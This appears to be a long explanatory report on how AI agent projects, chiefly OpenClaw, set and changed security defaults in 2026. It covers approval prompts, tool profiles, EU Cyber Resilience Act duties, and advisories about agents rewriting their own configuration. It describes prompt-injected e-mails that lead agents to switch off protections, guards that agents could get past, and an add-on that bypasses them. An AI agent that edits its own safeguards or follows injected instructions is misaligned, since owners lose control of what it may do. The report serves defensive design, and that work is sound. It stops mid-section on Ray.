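According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when they learn of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet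 from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Much open-source software is not subject to the manufacturer's duties. According to the European Commission's summary of the Act, supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise the software. The Act also does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for. The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 confirms that freely available open-source software is generally out of scope unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, according to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*. Under the Act's recitals, frequent releases alone do not make a project commercial.

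The Act also creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers, called open-source software stewards. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to the development of open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. They have reporting duties to the extent that they are involved in development. They cannot be fined for breaking these rules.

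| Who | Must ship secure defaults? | Must report exploited vulnerabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor to someone else's project | No | No |
| Volunteers who publish an agent and do not monetise it | No | No |
| Foundation that acts as a steward | No, but needs a security policy | Yes, to the extent it is involved in development |
| Company that sells a product containing the agent | Yes, from 11 December 2027 | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |

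The starting date for reporting is less clear for stewards than for manufacturers. ENISA's factsheet gives 11 September 2026 for manufacturers, then adds stewards without a separate date. In the Act, that date applies only to Article 14, which covers manufacturers' reporting, while the stewards' duty to report is in Article 24. Read literally, the Act would not require stewards to report until December 2027. A foundation that learns of an attack before then would be safer reporting it.

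### What could reach an agent project run by a foundation

In February 2026 Steinberger announced that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. A foundation that runs an agent's repository and supports its maintainers could well be a steward if the software is meant for business use. As a steward, it would need the written policy and have to be ready to report. The secure-by-default requirement would not bind it directly, so it could legally keep approval prompts off.

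Pressure for stricter defaults could still come from companies that build on the agent. A manufacturer that sells a computer with OpenClaw installed would be responsible for the whole product, including the open-source parts, and would have to take due care in choosing them. It could tighten the agent's defaults itself, just as E2B's script already loosens them, or ask the project for stricter ones. The foundation could also become a manufacturer if it sold a version of the agent. It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that only offers the agent as an online service, because the Act applies to remote processing mainly where a product needs it to work.

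The main rules do not take effect until December 2027, so nobody has yet tested how they apply to agents. The Commission's guidance may influence national authorities but is not legally binding, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* points out. A manufacturer could argue that an agent exists to run commands, so allowing them by default is compatible with a secure configuration. That argument is stronger for an agent inside a sandbox than for one that can run any command on the owner's machine without asking.

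Changing a default could also have legal consequences. A product already on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the main requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Under the Act, substantial modifications include changes that affect the product's compliance with the security requirements. Turning off approval prompts for every user might qualify, even as a one-line edit, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the modified product complies.

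The reporting rules raise a similar difficulty. OpenClaw's security policy does not count a panel that its owner has exposed to the internet as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for weaknesses that a project has declared out of scope. If attackers began taking over agents through a permissive default, a steward could not safely cite its own policy as a reason not to report.

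## What happened when agent projects changed their defaults?

In March and April 2026, OpenClaw's developers changed two of its most important defaults: which tools a new agent gets, and whether the agent asks before running commands on the owner's machine. The first change left new agents so limited that users complained, and the developers reversed most of it within about a week. The second change, which got one line in the release notes, let agents run any command without asking, even on machines where OpenClaw was already installed.

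### March 2026: agents that could only chat

Before version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw's setup program left `tools.profile` blank, so a new agent had all the core tools. In that version, setup began setting the profile to `messaging`, which lets an agent send messages and look up earlier conversations but not open files, run commands or control a browser.

OpenClaw (2026) listed the change first under "Breaking" in the release notes. The title of the commit (a recorded edit to the code) contains an exclamation mark, which commonly flags a change that may break existing uses. The setup guide's brief explanation was that owners should have to opt in to broad access to files and commands.

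The OpenClaw release came out on 3 March, according to an analysis published three days later by CoClaw (2026), an unofficial site. The analysis cites two user reports of agents that had become chat-only (issues 34810 and 36968 in OpenClaw's tracker). CoClaw argued that OpenClaw had spent months attracting people with an assistant that edits files, runs commands and completes tasks, and that a fresh install no longer worked that way.

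Upgrading did not change the profile on existing machines, because `messaging` was a default for new installs. But the code in OpenClaw's commit shows that setup fills in a blank profile whenever it runs, so an owner who upgraded and then ran setup again could have lost most of the agent's tools. This may explain a complaint on ClawKit, another unofficial site, that mentions both a fresh install and an upgrade to 2026.3.2. The complaint also includes an error about missing authentication headers, which probably had a different cause. ClawKit's remedy was to set the profile to `coding` and restart the Gateway, which takes one line in a terminal but requires the owner to know that the setting exists.

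On 5 March, a developer drafted a different solution, OpenClaw's *Onboard: add tools profile selection*. Setup would ask each new owner to choose between four profiles, each with a one-line description. The description of `messaging` included a warning that the agent would have no files, shell or browser automation, and the one for `full` mentioned "higher-risk capabilities". The question would have appeared even in the quick-start route. `messaging` was preselected, so an owner who just pressed Enter would still have got a chat-only agent, but would have seen the warning first.

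The developers don't seem to have merged this step. According to OpenClaw's documentation on the main branch on 23 March, setup chooses `coding` without asking, and the November description of the classic setup wizard doesn't include such a question.

OpenClaw restored the file and command tools in version 2026.3.7. The commit *fix: default local onboarding tools profile to coding* changed the tools profile that setup writes from `messaging` to `coding`, and the release notes listed the change under "Fixes". The new setup guide explained that owners would keep file and command tools without getting the unrestricted `full` profile.

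It is fair to call this a fix for owners whose new agents couldn't open a file. But it also expanded what new agents could do compared with 2026.3.2, because an owner who accepted the defaults now got an agent that could run commands. New installations still ended the month with somewhat fewer tools than they would have had in February, since `coding` allows less than a blank profile.

### What the tests checked

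Both March commits included automated tests. One test, added with `messaging`, checked that setup wrote the value of the constant `ONBOARDING_DEFAULT_TOOLS_PROFILE`, so it passes whatever that value is. Another ran the whole setup program and expected `messaging` in the resulting file.

When the developers restored `coding`, they edited the second test to match:

`expect(cfg?.tools?.profile).toBe("coding")`

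They also added a test that the constant itself equals `coding`. The tests record which value the developers chose but not which values would be acceptable, so the next deliberate change needs only the same edit.

A policy test would check a rule that several values could satisfy. For example, it could require any new agent that can run commands on the host to have an allowlist, approval prompts or a sandbox. Restoring `coding` in March would probably have passed, because host commands still had a stricter default then. The April change would have failed, and the developers would have had to edit the rule itself, which is harder to present as routine maintenance.

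### April 2026: commands without prompts

OpenClaw's earlier commit *fix: default exec security to allowlist* had limited host commands to programs on a list if the owner had set no policy. Version 2026.4.2 replaced this default with the policy `full` and turned off approval prompts. In the release notes, OpenClaw (2026) called the combination "YOLO mode" ("you only live once").

The entry is the fifth of fifteen under "Changes", between one about opening OpenClaw from Android's assistant button and one about model providers. Eleven of the fifteen link to a pull request, where a reader could look for the discussion. This one has no link, contributor's name or stated reason. The "Breaking" section of the same notes covers two settings for web search and web fetching that had moved within the configuration.

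Unlike the March changes, this one altered a fallback default, so upgrading could affect existing installations. Owners who had written a stricter policy in either the configuration or the approvals record kept it, but those who had left both blank got an agent that could run anything without asking.

An owner's exposure therefore depended on when they first installed OpenClaw. The table applies to an owner who accepted every default, never reran setup, had no sandbox and then upgraded to 2026.4.2.

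| First installed | Tool profile | After the upgrade, the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2026.3.2 | Blank | Runs any command without asking |
| 2026.3.2 until the restoration | `messaging` | Still can't run commands |
| After the restoration | `coding` | Runs any command without asking |

Only people who got the chat-only `messaging` default in early March were thus protected in April, provided they had not followed the advice to switch to `coding`. The developers had withdrawn `messaging` because it was too strict, but no other default still kept an agent away from the shell.

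Another change in the same notes made mistakes in the approvals record riskier. OpenClaw began to replace invalid values there with the documented default so that they wouldn't corrupt the policy. Suppose an owner had misspelled "always" by typing `"ask": "allways"` and had set nothing else. The two changes together imply that OpenClaw would replace the value with the default of no prompts. Before the April change, the same replacement would have applied a stricter default. A project that loosens a default should therefore check what else falls back to it.

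The new default also affected Anthropic's Claude Code, which OpenClaw can use to do some of its work. According to OpenClaw's documentation for version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw started Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off Claude Code's own prompts, when OpenClaw's no-prompt policy was in effect. Since that policy was the default, a user could lose the checks in both programs without changing a setting in either.

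OpenClaw later removed this link. According to the documentation of 25 November, OpenClaw starts Claude Code in the ordinary permission mode and applies its own policy to each command.

### Which changes did OpenClaw call breaking?

These episodes suggest that OpenClaw tended to label restrictions as breaking changes and release expansions under milder headings. Other changes from 2026 fit this pattern only partly.

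| Version | Change | Effect | Place in the notes | Can an upgrade alone affect existing owners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.2 | New agents get `messaging` | Restricting | Breaking | No |
| 2026.3.2 | Messages can go to outside coding agents | Expanding | Breaking | Yes |
| 2026.3.2 | Sandboxed workspace is read-only unless set to `rw` | Restricting | Fixes | Yes |
| 2026.3.7 | New agents get `coding` | Expanding | Fixes | No |
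| 2026.3.31-beta.1 | Stricter checks when installing plugins | Restricting | Breaking | Yes, at the next plugin installation |
| 2026.4.2 | Host commands run without prompts | Expanding | Changes | Yes |
| 2026.4.2 | Local programs can gain a new role silently | Expanding | Fixes | Yes |
| 2026.9.2 | Agents can read each other's conversations | Expanding | Upgrade note at the top | Yes |

Two of the three restrictions are listed under "Breaking", compared with one of the five expansions. These eight changes were picked for their security effects and are too few to support a firm conclusion. A full count would have to cover every release of the year.

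The clearest counterexample is the second row, on the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which OpenClaw uses to hand parts of a conversation to other coding agents. From version 2026.3.2, this handoff was on unless the owner had turned it off. The default mattered for security because ACP agents run on the host, and another entry in the same release notes describes a change that stops sandboxed sessions from escaping the sandbox by starting them. OpenClaw marked the new default as breaking and included the setting that turns it off.

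The labels depend more on whether the developers expected something to stop working than on the direction of the change. Owners might notice if a different agent began to answer them, and they would certainly notice if the agent lost its tools or a plugin failed to install. OpenClaw (2026) listed the new plugin checks under "Breaking" for the same reason, since they block an installation when a scan finds seriously dangerous code. The search settings that moved in April could fail until the owner ran a repair command. Approval prompts, by contrast, can disappear without causing an error.

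"Fixes" seems to cover changes that the developers saw as restoring intended behaviour, whether they tightened or loosened security. The read-only workspace closed a gap in the sandbox. The silent role change stopped errors, introduced in 2026.3.31, in which programs on the owner's machine failed because they lacked pairing approval.

Owners could reasonably use OpenClaw's "Breaking" heading to check whether a setup would survive an upgrade, but it was a poor guide to whether the agent would gain new powers. An owner who read only that section in April would have learned about two search settings, but not that approval prompts had ended.

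The September change shows that OpenClaw can warn users prominently when it expands agents' access. The change let agents with the right tools read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, if the relevant settings were blank. OpenClaw put a note about this near the top of *v2026.9.2* (2026), before the account of 1,245 merged pull requests. It advised people who run several agents on one Gateway to review their settings before upgrading, and to use separate Gateways for users who don't trust each other.

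The note reaches the right people at the right time, but they still have to keep the old, narrower setting themselves. If an owner's upgrades are automatic, the wider access takes effect before the owner has read the note. The developers could have avoided this by having the upgrade write the old setting into existing configurations.

### OpenClaw's defaults since April

OpenClaw still ran commands on the host without prompts by default on 25 November 2026, according to its documentation. Several related defaults had become stricter by then.

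The clearest improvement concerns prompts that nobody can answer. The documentation for version 2026.5.7 gave the default for these prompts as `deny` in one place, but included `full`, which lets the command run, in a table of the default no-prompt settings. By version 2026.6.9, a blank value clearly meant `deny`, according to OpenClaw.

This setting doesn't affect owners who have prompts turned off. It matters to owners who have turned them on and assume that an unanswered request will be denied. With `full` as the fallback, a command waiting for approval could run because the owner was asleep and didn't answer.

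Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has limited each "always allow" approval to the directory where the owner gave it. Earlier approvals weren't tied to a directory, and they stopped working on upgrade, so owners had to approve those commands again. Rules that owners had written by hand didn't change. OpenClaw could tell the two apart because each generated entry carries a label giving its source. The setup program could label the values it writes in the same way.

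OpenClaw has also merged its separate settings for command policy and prompts into one, `tools.exec.mode`. If an owner had set only one of the old settings, the repair tool doesn't fill in the other, and the owner has to specify the intended policy. This is sensible because the default for the unset setting changed in April, so an owner who set only one in February may have relied on a default that no longer exists.

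Other changes gave owners more control without changing the defaults. In version 2026.5.12-beta.1, OpenClaw (2026) began letting owners write tool policies that depend on who sent the message. For instance, an owner can let a colleague question the agent but not use its more dangerous tools.

Setup has meanwhile become quicker and more permissive. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026) lists, under "Improvements", a shorter quick-start route that can take a new owner to the web dashboard after a single choice. By 24 November, according to OpenClaw's *CLI setup reference*, that route gave the agent full access to the machine if the owner made no further choices, but left consent to telemetry (the reporting of usage data to the developers) unset.

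The quick-start route also records that the owner has acknowledged the security risks, although it shows only a one-line pointer to the security guide. The custom route displays the full warning and prompts for confirmation. It apparently also includes a question about how much access the agent should have, similar to the one proposed in March. Only owners who chose the longer setup see that question, and they are probably the least likely to accept a default without thinking.

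### AutoGen and LangChain

Two older projects restricted risky defaults in 2024. Both are libraries for programmers who build agents, so the first person to see an error message can edit the code.

AutoGen, a framework started by Microsoft researchers, lets several agents work together, and some of them run code written by a language model. Until January 2024, this code ran directly on the programmer's machine unless the program specified otherwise. Version 0.2.8 made running it in a Docker container the default. AutoGen's developers announced this as a breaking change and explained in a blog post that new users could easily overlook the risk of running generated code.

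AutoGen's new default applied whenever a program didn't set `use_docker` itself, so it affected existing programs as soon as their developers upgraded. If Docker wasn't running, AutoGen stopped with an error that listed the remedies: starting Docker, setting `use_docker` to `False` in the program, or turning off the requirement through an environment variable. Developers therefore got an explanation of the change and had to choose explicitly to keep the old behaviour.

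Many people simply turned the safer default off, as PyTorch users did when PyTorch restricted how model files are loaded. Some of AutoGen's own example notebooks set `use_docker` to `False`, next to a comment that Docker is safer. This made sense for examples that should run on any laptop, but people copy examples into their own programs.

LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to data and tools, went further and removed some defaults. One of its functions creates an agent that answers questions about a table of data by writing and running Python code. Since 2024, programmers have had to pass `allow_dangerous_code=True` to create this agent. Tools that send web requests require a similar argument (`allow_dangerous_requests`), as do functions that load saved data in Python's pickle format (`allow_dangerous_deserialization`).

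This design leaves no unset option whose meaning a later release could change. The risky choice is written in the program under a name that reviewers can search for and will probably notice. Programmers only have to add one argument once, but some will paste it from the error message without thinking, and the people who use the finished program never see the word "dangerous".

An agent for ordinary users would need to ask its question during setup instead. OpenClaw's abandoned profile step was close to LangChain's approach, but it preselected an answer.

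### The case for looser defaults

The complaints in March show a possible drawback of strict defaults. Someone who installs an agent to organise files and finds that it can only chat may conclude that the program is broken and follow the first advice that gets it working. ClawKit recommended the fairly moderate `coding` profile, but another site could just as easily have recommended `full`.

Frequent prompts also cause problems, because people stop reading them. They are awkward for an agent like OpenClaw, which may work overnight or take instructions from a phone. If the agent needs approval overnight and nobody answers, a strict fallback makes the job fail. Version 2026.4.2 eased this problem by making approvals easier to give in chat, but it also turned prompts off by default. The developers therefore gave owners no time to try the less drastic remedy before removing the prompts.

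These arguments justify `coding` better than they justify unrestricted commands. An agent can hardly do useful work on files without tools to read and edit them, but it can do a good deal of work when its commands are limited by an allowlist with occasional prompts, or by a sandbox.

OpenClaw's developers have conceded part of this. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* described running without prompts as useful for trusted machines and external sandboxes but "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use". It offered `auto` mode, in which a language model reviews commands that aren't on the allowlist, as an alternative. OpenClaw sends the model the command, its arguments, the directory and some details about the machine. If the review fails, for instance because the model is unavailable, OpenClaw asks the owner.

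The reviewing model can differ from the one that runs the agent, so an owner can use a small local model for ordinary work and a stronger one for reviews. The reviewer is instructed to treat the command and file names as untrusted, and to pass the decision to a person if that text contains an attempt to influence the result. This should help against prompt injection, but the reviewer is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have shaped. The announcement gives no error rates.

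The developers wrote that they were "not changing the default today" and would consider changing it if the reviewer proved useful. They also wanted to protect people without taking away the operator's choice. Preserving that choice is a good reason to keep the no-prompt mode available but a weaker reason to make it the default, since an owner who wanted it could select it with one command.

Anthropic took the same idea further in August 2026, when it made automatic permission mode the default in Claude Code. Users no longer approve each risky action by hand unless they choose to. Because Claude Code is a company's product, Anthropic can make such a change without a public proposal. For users who had relied on manual approval, the change was capability-expanding, but it replaced the human check with an automated one. By contrast, OpenClaw's April change removed the human check and left the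 automated one for owners to turn on.

Claude Code's interface calls its manual approval mode "Manual", but in configuration files the value for this mode is `default`, according to Anthropic's documentation. The setting `"defaultMode": "default"` therefore keeps manual approval, although an administrator could easily think it follows whatever default Anthropic currently ships.

What a configuration value does can also change after an owner has chosen it. When OpenClaw announced its reviewer, the model could approve only low-risk commands. By 27 November, it could also approve medium-risk ones, according to OpenClaw. It could now refuse a command and give the agent a reason, and on the Gateway, three refusals in a row brought in a person. Some of these changes add safeguards, but an owner who had selected `auto` under the original description now had a reviewer with wider authority without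 having edited the configuration. Comparing the two versions' default values would not have revealed this, because `auto` was never the default and its name had not changed.

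## Who may change an agent's configuration once it is running?

Most programs change their settings only when a person opens a settings page or edits a file, but someone can talk an agent into changing its owner's settings if it has a tool that edits its own configuration. For example, an attacker can e-mail it a prompt injection with instructions to switch off a protection. The agent saves the new value in its configuration file, so the change still applies after the conversation ends and the program restarts.

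### Who can write to the configuration

At least seven parties can change the settings of an OpenClaw installation. The last column of the table suggests how much authority each one needs, though OpenClaw sometimes allows more.

| Writer | How it can change settings | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Settings page, command line or text editor | Any setting |
| Setup program | Writes new-install defaults | Blank settings, and whatever the operator chooses |
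| Update | Changes what a blank setting means, or repairs old entries | Repairs that keep existing protections |
| Plugin | Runs its own code inside the Gateway | Its own settings |
| Files in a project folder | May include scripts that run automatically | None until the operator accepts them |
| Chat participant | Sends chat commands | None unless the operator has named that person |
| Agent | Uses a tool or a shell command | Harmless settings; anything else with a person's approval |

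Updates can exceed this authority. By default, OpenClaw's agents can send messages from one chat service to another, and upgrades turn this on wherever the owner left the setting blank, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*.

Plugins are hard to limit after installation because they run in the same process as the Gateway. OpenClaw tells owners to treat them as trusted code, so the owner's main decision is whether to install one.

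Scripts in a project folder could also rewrite an agent's configuration, and this risk is easier to overlook. Git hooks are scripts in a code repository that run automatically when someone commits or checks out code, and a hook running on the host could make such a change. According to *v2026.8.1*, OpenClaw now ignores these hooks in the working copies it manages unless an administrator deliberately runs a separate setup script. Projects that relied on hooks have to move that work into the script.

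Operators have full authority but can still make mistakes. For example, a tool that reads an incomplete copy of the configuration and writes it back could erase an allowlist. OpenClaw's *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* therefore requires tools to state which revision they are changing, and to name any list that a partial update removes entries from. Partial updates also save every value the tool supplies, even one that matches the current default, so later changes to the default won't affect that setting.

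While answering an approval prompt in Docker's agent, a user can press a single key to switch the session to autonomous mode, in which almost everything runs without approval. The user has the authority to do this, but the option appears just when someone tired of prompts is most likely to take it.

### The list that OpenClaw's settings outgrew

In April 2026, OpenClaw's agents could change the configuration through a tool called `gateway`, which was available only when the agent was working for an owner. A guard in the code checked each change. In a copy of the code from 18 April, OpenClaw (2026) had the guard work as follows:

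1. It read the current configuration.
2. It worked out what the configuration would be after the agent's change.
3. It compared six protected settings, all concerning shell commands, and refused the change if any of them differed.
4. It refused the change if it would turn on a flag that OpenClaw's security audit considers dangerous.

Anything else went through. The fourth check arrived in version 2026.4.14, according to Claw Times.

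The guard rejected any change to the six settings, so an agent couldn't tighten them either. Two of the six were the command policy and the approval prompt, which version 2026.4.2 had just set to their loosest values by default. On an installation with those defaults, the approval prompt was off and the guard stopped the agent from turning it on.

It also missed many other settings. *OpenClaw* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), an advisory published on 25 April in GitHub's public vulnerability catalogue, lists several, including the sandbox policy, the Gateway's authentication, which plugins were on, and which MCP servers the agent could use. A model that had followed an injected instruction could save changes to any of these. Version 2026.4.20 extended the list of protected settings to include them, along with settings for individual agents and entries inside lists, since the same protection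 can appear at several places in the configuration.

The longer list wasn't complete either. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), published on 5 May, explained that developers maintained the list by hand and it had not kept up with the configuration. Agents could still change some settings that affected command execution, network connections, the forwarding of passwords and keys, and the operator's own policies. Anyone who had upgraded only to 2026.4.20, the version the April advisory listed as fixed, was still exposed.

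Version 2026.4.23 replaced the forbidden list with a permitted list. Agents could change a few prompt and model settings, and settings that control whether they respond only when mentioned. The guard blocked all other changes before the request reached the Gateway.

The April flaw has a medium rating in the catalogue and the May flaw has a high one, although both required access to the same owner-only tool. The reason given in the May advisory for its rating is that the model is "not a trusted principal" in OpenClaw's security model. This means the model does not have the owner's authority even when it is working for the owner.

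### Forbidden and permitted lists

Extending the forbidden list could not solve the problem for long. Suppose one project forbids its agent to change `exec.ask`, which controls approval prompts, and another lets its agent change only `reply.language`. Both then add a setting called `mail.autoSend`, which lets the agent send e-mail without asking, and both forget to update their lists. Only the first project's agent can then change the new setting.

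| Setting the agent tries to change | Project with a forbidden list | Project with a permitted list |
|---|---|---|
| `exec.ask` | Refused | Refused |
| `reply.language` | Saved | Saved |
| `mail.autoSend` (new) | Saved | Refused |

A forbidden list and a permitted list give the same results until someone adds a setting. A forbidden list leaves the new setting writable until a developer remembers to protect it, while a permitted list protects it until a developer chooses to make it writable. The security company Miggo describes this default protection as the main benefit of OpenClaw's fix.

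Omissions are also easier to notice in a list of permitted settings than in a list of forbidden ones. If a permitted list omits a harmless setting, the agent refuses a reasonable request and the user complains, whereas a dangerous setting missing from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until an attack or an audit. OpenClaw's permitted list was too short for some users. Version 2026.8.1 began permitting changes to the default model and made the agent explain why it had refused to change a protected setting.

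Each entry in a list of permitted settings should name one setting. If an entry permits a whole group, a dangerous setting added to that group later becomes writable automatically. Prompt and model settings also carry some risk, because a saved prompt can bring an attacker's instruction into later conversations, and a different model may be easier to manipulate or may require sending the owner's data to another company.

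### What replaced the permitted list

By November 2026, OpenClaw had removed the `gateway` tool's ability to write configuration. Agents now request changes through a tool called `openclaw`, which passes each request to a built-in setup agent. The setup agent chooses from fixed operations, such as setting one value, creating an agent or installing a plugin, and the program validates the result.

The permissions of the session that requests a configuration change determine whether a person must approve it. In a restricted session, the owner receives a summary of the exact change and can allow it once or deny it. On chat services without approval buttons, the owner uses an `/approve` command, and replying "yes" doesn't count. The request expires after ten minutes, according to OpenClaw.

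According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, permitted changes apply without a prompt in a session with full access, even if it has that access only by default. An owner can require approval everywhere by setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to `false`. The agent can't use automatic approval to widen its own authority to make changes; a person must approve the change, or the operator must make it directly.

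OpenClaw seems to have loosened this rule. An undated version of its documentation requires approval in the operator's interface for every change an agent delegates. The notes for version 2026.8.1 include a fix that told messaging users they couldn't approve such changes from chat, which fits the stricter rule. Approving changes from chat is a convenience that still involves a person, but applying them automatically by default expands the agent's capabilities.

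An agent with full access may run any command on the host, so it can already edit the configuration file from the shell, and a prompt in the `openclaw` tool would stop few determined attacks. This is a reasonable argument for omitting the prompt, but the May advisory described the guard as the boundary between model and operator, and full access mostly removes that boundary.

The rule can also weaken other restrictions an owner has set. Suppose an owner denies an agent the `exec` tool but selects full access for its session. If the agent has the `openclaw` tool, it can still make changes that lead to code running on the host, such as installing a plugin. OpenClaw documents this and recommends setting automatic approval to `false`, but few people would expect "full access" to let an agent get around the `exec` restriction.

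New agents from the quick-start setup normally lack the `openclaw` tool because the `coding` profile leaves it out, but they can still edit the configuration from the shell. They can also edit it with file tools if their working folder is as broad as the owner's home directory, where OpenClaw keeps its configuration. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about one of these file tools, `apply_patch`. *Tool and agent permissions* says the tool is limited to the workspace by default, while *Session permission modes* says it can write outside the workspace when it runs on the host.

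### Chat commands that changed settings

Permission to talk to an agent should not include permission to configure it. OpenClaw has had at least two vulnerabilities in which a chat command failed to keep the two permissions separate.

OpenClaw's `/allowlist` command edits the list of people who may reach the agent. A client with ordinary write permission could use it to save changes that only administrators could make directly, according to GitHub Advisory Database (2026). The March advisory recommended checking for administrator permission before the command writes anything. It called OpenClaw's separate policy on configuration writes useful but not a replacement for this check.

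The other flaw was in QQBot, which connects OpenClaw to the Chinese chat service QQ. Anyone who could reach its streaming command could change the configuration, even if the owner had not listed them by name, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026). An owner might use a wildcard to let anyone talk to the agent without meaning to let everyone change its settings. The advisory, published on 2 July, rated the flaw's severity as high. Version 2026.4.29 had already fixed it. The advisory doesn't specify which settings the command could change, so the practical harm is hard to judge.

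Adding the check to commands one by one has the same weakness as a forbidden list, because the next new command may lack it. A safer design puts the check in the code that saves the configuration, so that every command that changes the configuration has to pass it.

OpenClaw's rescue mode is much stricter. It lets an owner repair a broken installation from a chat service, using exact commands that no model interprets. It works only in the owner's direct messages, and the owner must confirm each lasting change with a second message. Rescue mode is available only if the sandbox is off and commands run without prompts, because an owner who chose those settings has already given the program that much authority. Owners with stricter settings have to make repairs on the machine itself.

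### Marking, protecting and logging settings

A project could avoid separate lists by recording each setting's sensitivity where the code defines it. The definition of `mail.autoSend` would include its type, its default and a mark such as `agentWritable: false`. The guard, the security audit and the documentation could then use the same mark. OpenClaw's April guard did a little of this by taking its dangerous flags from the audit's list.

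According to OpenClaw's *Manifest config and secret fields*, a plugin's developer can also mark which settings hold secrets and which values are dangerous, such as `true` for a setting that admits unverified senders. OpenClaw then warns about the dangerous values and hides the secrets on its settings page. Each danger mark must name one exact value, which works for an on/off switch but not for a list of permitted senders, where the danger depends on who is on the list.

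A plugin developer can leave out both kinds of mark, and the settings then get neither the warning nor the concealment. A build check could reject any setting without a mark, which would go further than OpenClaw's existing check for schema changes. A contributor might still choose the wrong mark, but reviewers would see that choice in the pull request. The project's build can't check plugins published elsewhere, so the program should also treat unmarked settings as protected when it runs.

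Marks are useful only if the agent can't bypass the code that reads them. The configuration should therefore be stored where the agent's tools can't write to it, for example outside its sandbox or under a different user account. OpenClaw's sandbox can provide this separation, but it is off by default.

OpenClaw also offers `tools.gatewayPolicy`, a list of permitted tools for the whole installation, which takes effect only after a restart. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — tool policy*, the list can't contain wildcards, so a new tool stays unavailable until someone adds it by name. The policy is optional, and it doesn't restrict what a program does once the agent has started it, so an owner who permits `exec` still needs the sandbox.

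If a protection disappears, a log can show when and who was responsible. OpenClaw's change history covers the settings page, the command line, automatic repairs, operations by the setup agent and manual edits to the file. If someone edits the file while the Gateway is off, OpenClaw detects the edit when the Gateway next starts. Splunk's *Tracking configuration changes with audit logs*, which covers ordinary business software, warns that its logs miss changes made directly to files.

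OpenClaw records where a configuration write came from only if the writer supplies a label. If an agent edited the file from the shell, the history would probably show a manual edit, and an owner could mistake the agent's change for their own. For ordinary configuration writes, OpenClaw stores the names of changed settings but not their values, which keeps secrets out of the log but makes changes harder to reverse. By comparison, Ping Identity's server software records the user, how they logged in and a command that undoes the change.

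An agent's log also needs to record which session requested the change, which message prompted it and who approved it. If an injected e-mail caused the request, listing the owner as its author would hide the real source. The log should be stored where the agent can't alter it. OpenClaw keeps its history in a database in the owner's home directory, where an agent that can run any command could edit it.

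These protections are inconvenient for people who want an agent that configures itself. Someone who uses a phone to ask the agent to connect a new chat group may have to wait for an approval request, or go to the computer if the agent lacks the right tool.

Some users will look for ways around the restrictions. *Claw Config* (2026), hosted on the ClawHub registry, describes an add-on that lets agents edit their own OpenClaw settings through the command line. ClawHub scanned the add-on in May, after OpenClaw had introduced the permitted list, and warned that someone could bypass its protections. One add-on doesn't show how many people want this, but it does show that removing the built-in method can push them towards a less safe one. Letting the owner approve an exact change from chat is a better compromise, because the owner can delegate the work without giving the agent lasting authority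 over its settings.

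## When does an unsafe default count as a vulnerability, and how should it be disclosed?

Two security advisories covered a flaw that let OpenClaw's agents get around the guard on their own configuration. OpenClaw also stopped asking owners before running commands, a change that got one line in the release notes. Both let an injected instruction do more damage, but only the flaw counted as a vulnerability, because an existing protection had failed.

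### The rules on insecure defaults

The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of kinds of software mistakes, while the CVE catalogue lists individual flaws in particular products. The CWE entry *CWE-1188* covers products that start with an insecure default which the installer, administrator or maintainer is supposed to change. MITRE explains that developers often choose open values to make a product easy to use, and assume that the administrator can or should change them.

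CWE-1188's definition fits a factory password better than an agent's approval prompts. OpenClaw's developers don't expect every owner to turn prompts on, so the definition, read literally, doesn't cover their default. But a default that people are meant to keep will probably stay on more machines than one they are meant to change.

CVE numbering authorities decide whether a particular default gets a CVE. The CVE Program authorises these organisations to assign the numbers, and many of them make the software in question. The current version of the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026 and includes more guidance on defaults than before.

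| Setting | What the numbering authority does |
|---|---|
| A default with surprising or poorly documented effects on security | Should treat it as a vulnerability |
| A default that enables "direct exploitation" | Should treat it as a vulnerability |
| A default that is "consistently well-documented and widely-known" | May decide that it is not a vulnerability |
| A well-documented change that an authorised user made | Should not treat it as a vulnerability |
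| A default that the maker changed to address a vulnerability | Should accept the maker's judgement |

Documentation alone does not meet the test in the third row. A default is documented but not widely known if its warning is on a page that few people open, and a project can't have consistently documented a default that it changed last week. A default that meets both conditions may still get a CVE, because the rule permits the authority to refuse one but doesn't require it to. The same default can also enable direct exploitation, and the rules don't rank the two tests. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign a CVE.

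The software's maker usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and the responsible authority declines to assign it a number, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root has to make its own decision. A project's security policy therefore doesn't determine the outcome, though it can strongly influence it.

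### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that runs AI and other Python work across a cluster of computers. Users submit jobs through a dashboard or its API. Until late 2025, Ray had no built-in way to check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could reach the dashboard's port could run any program on the cluster.

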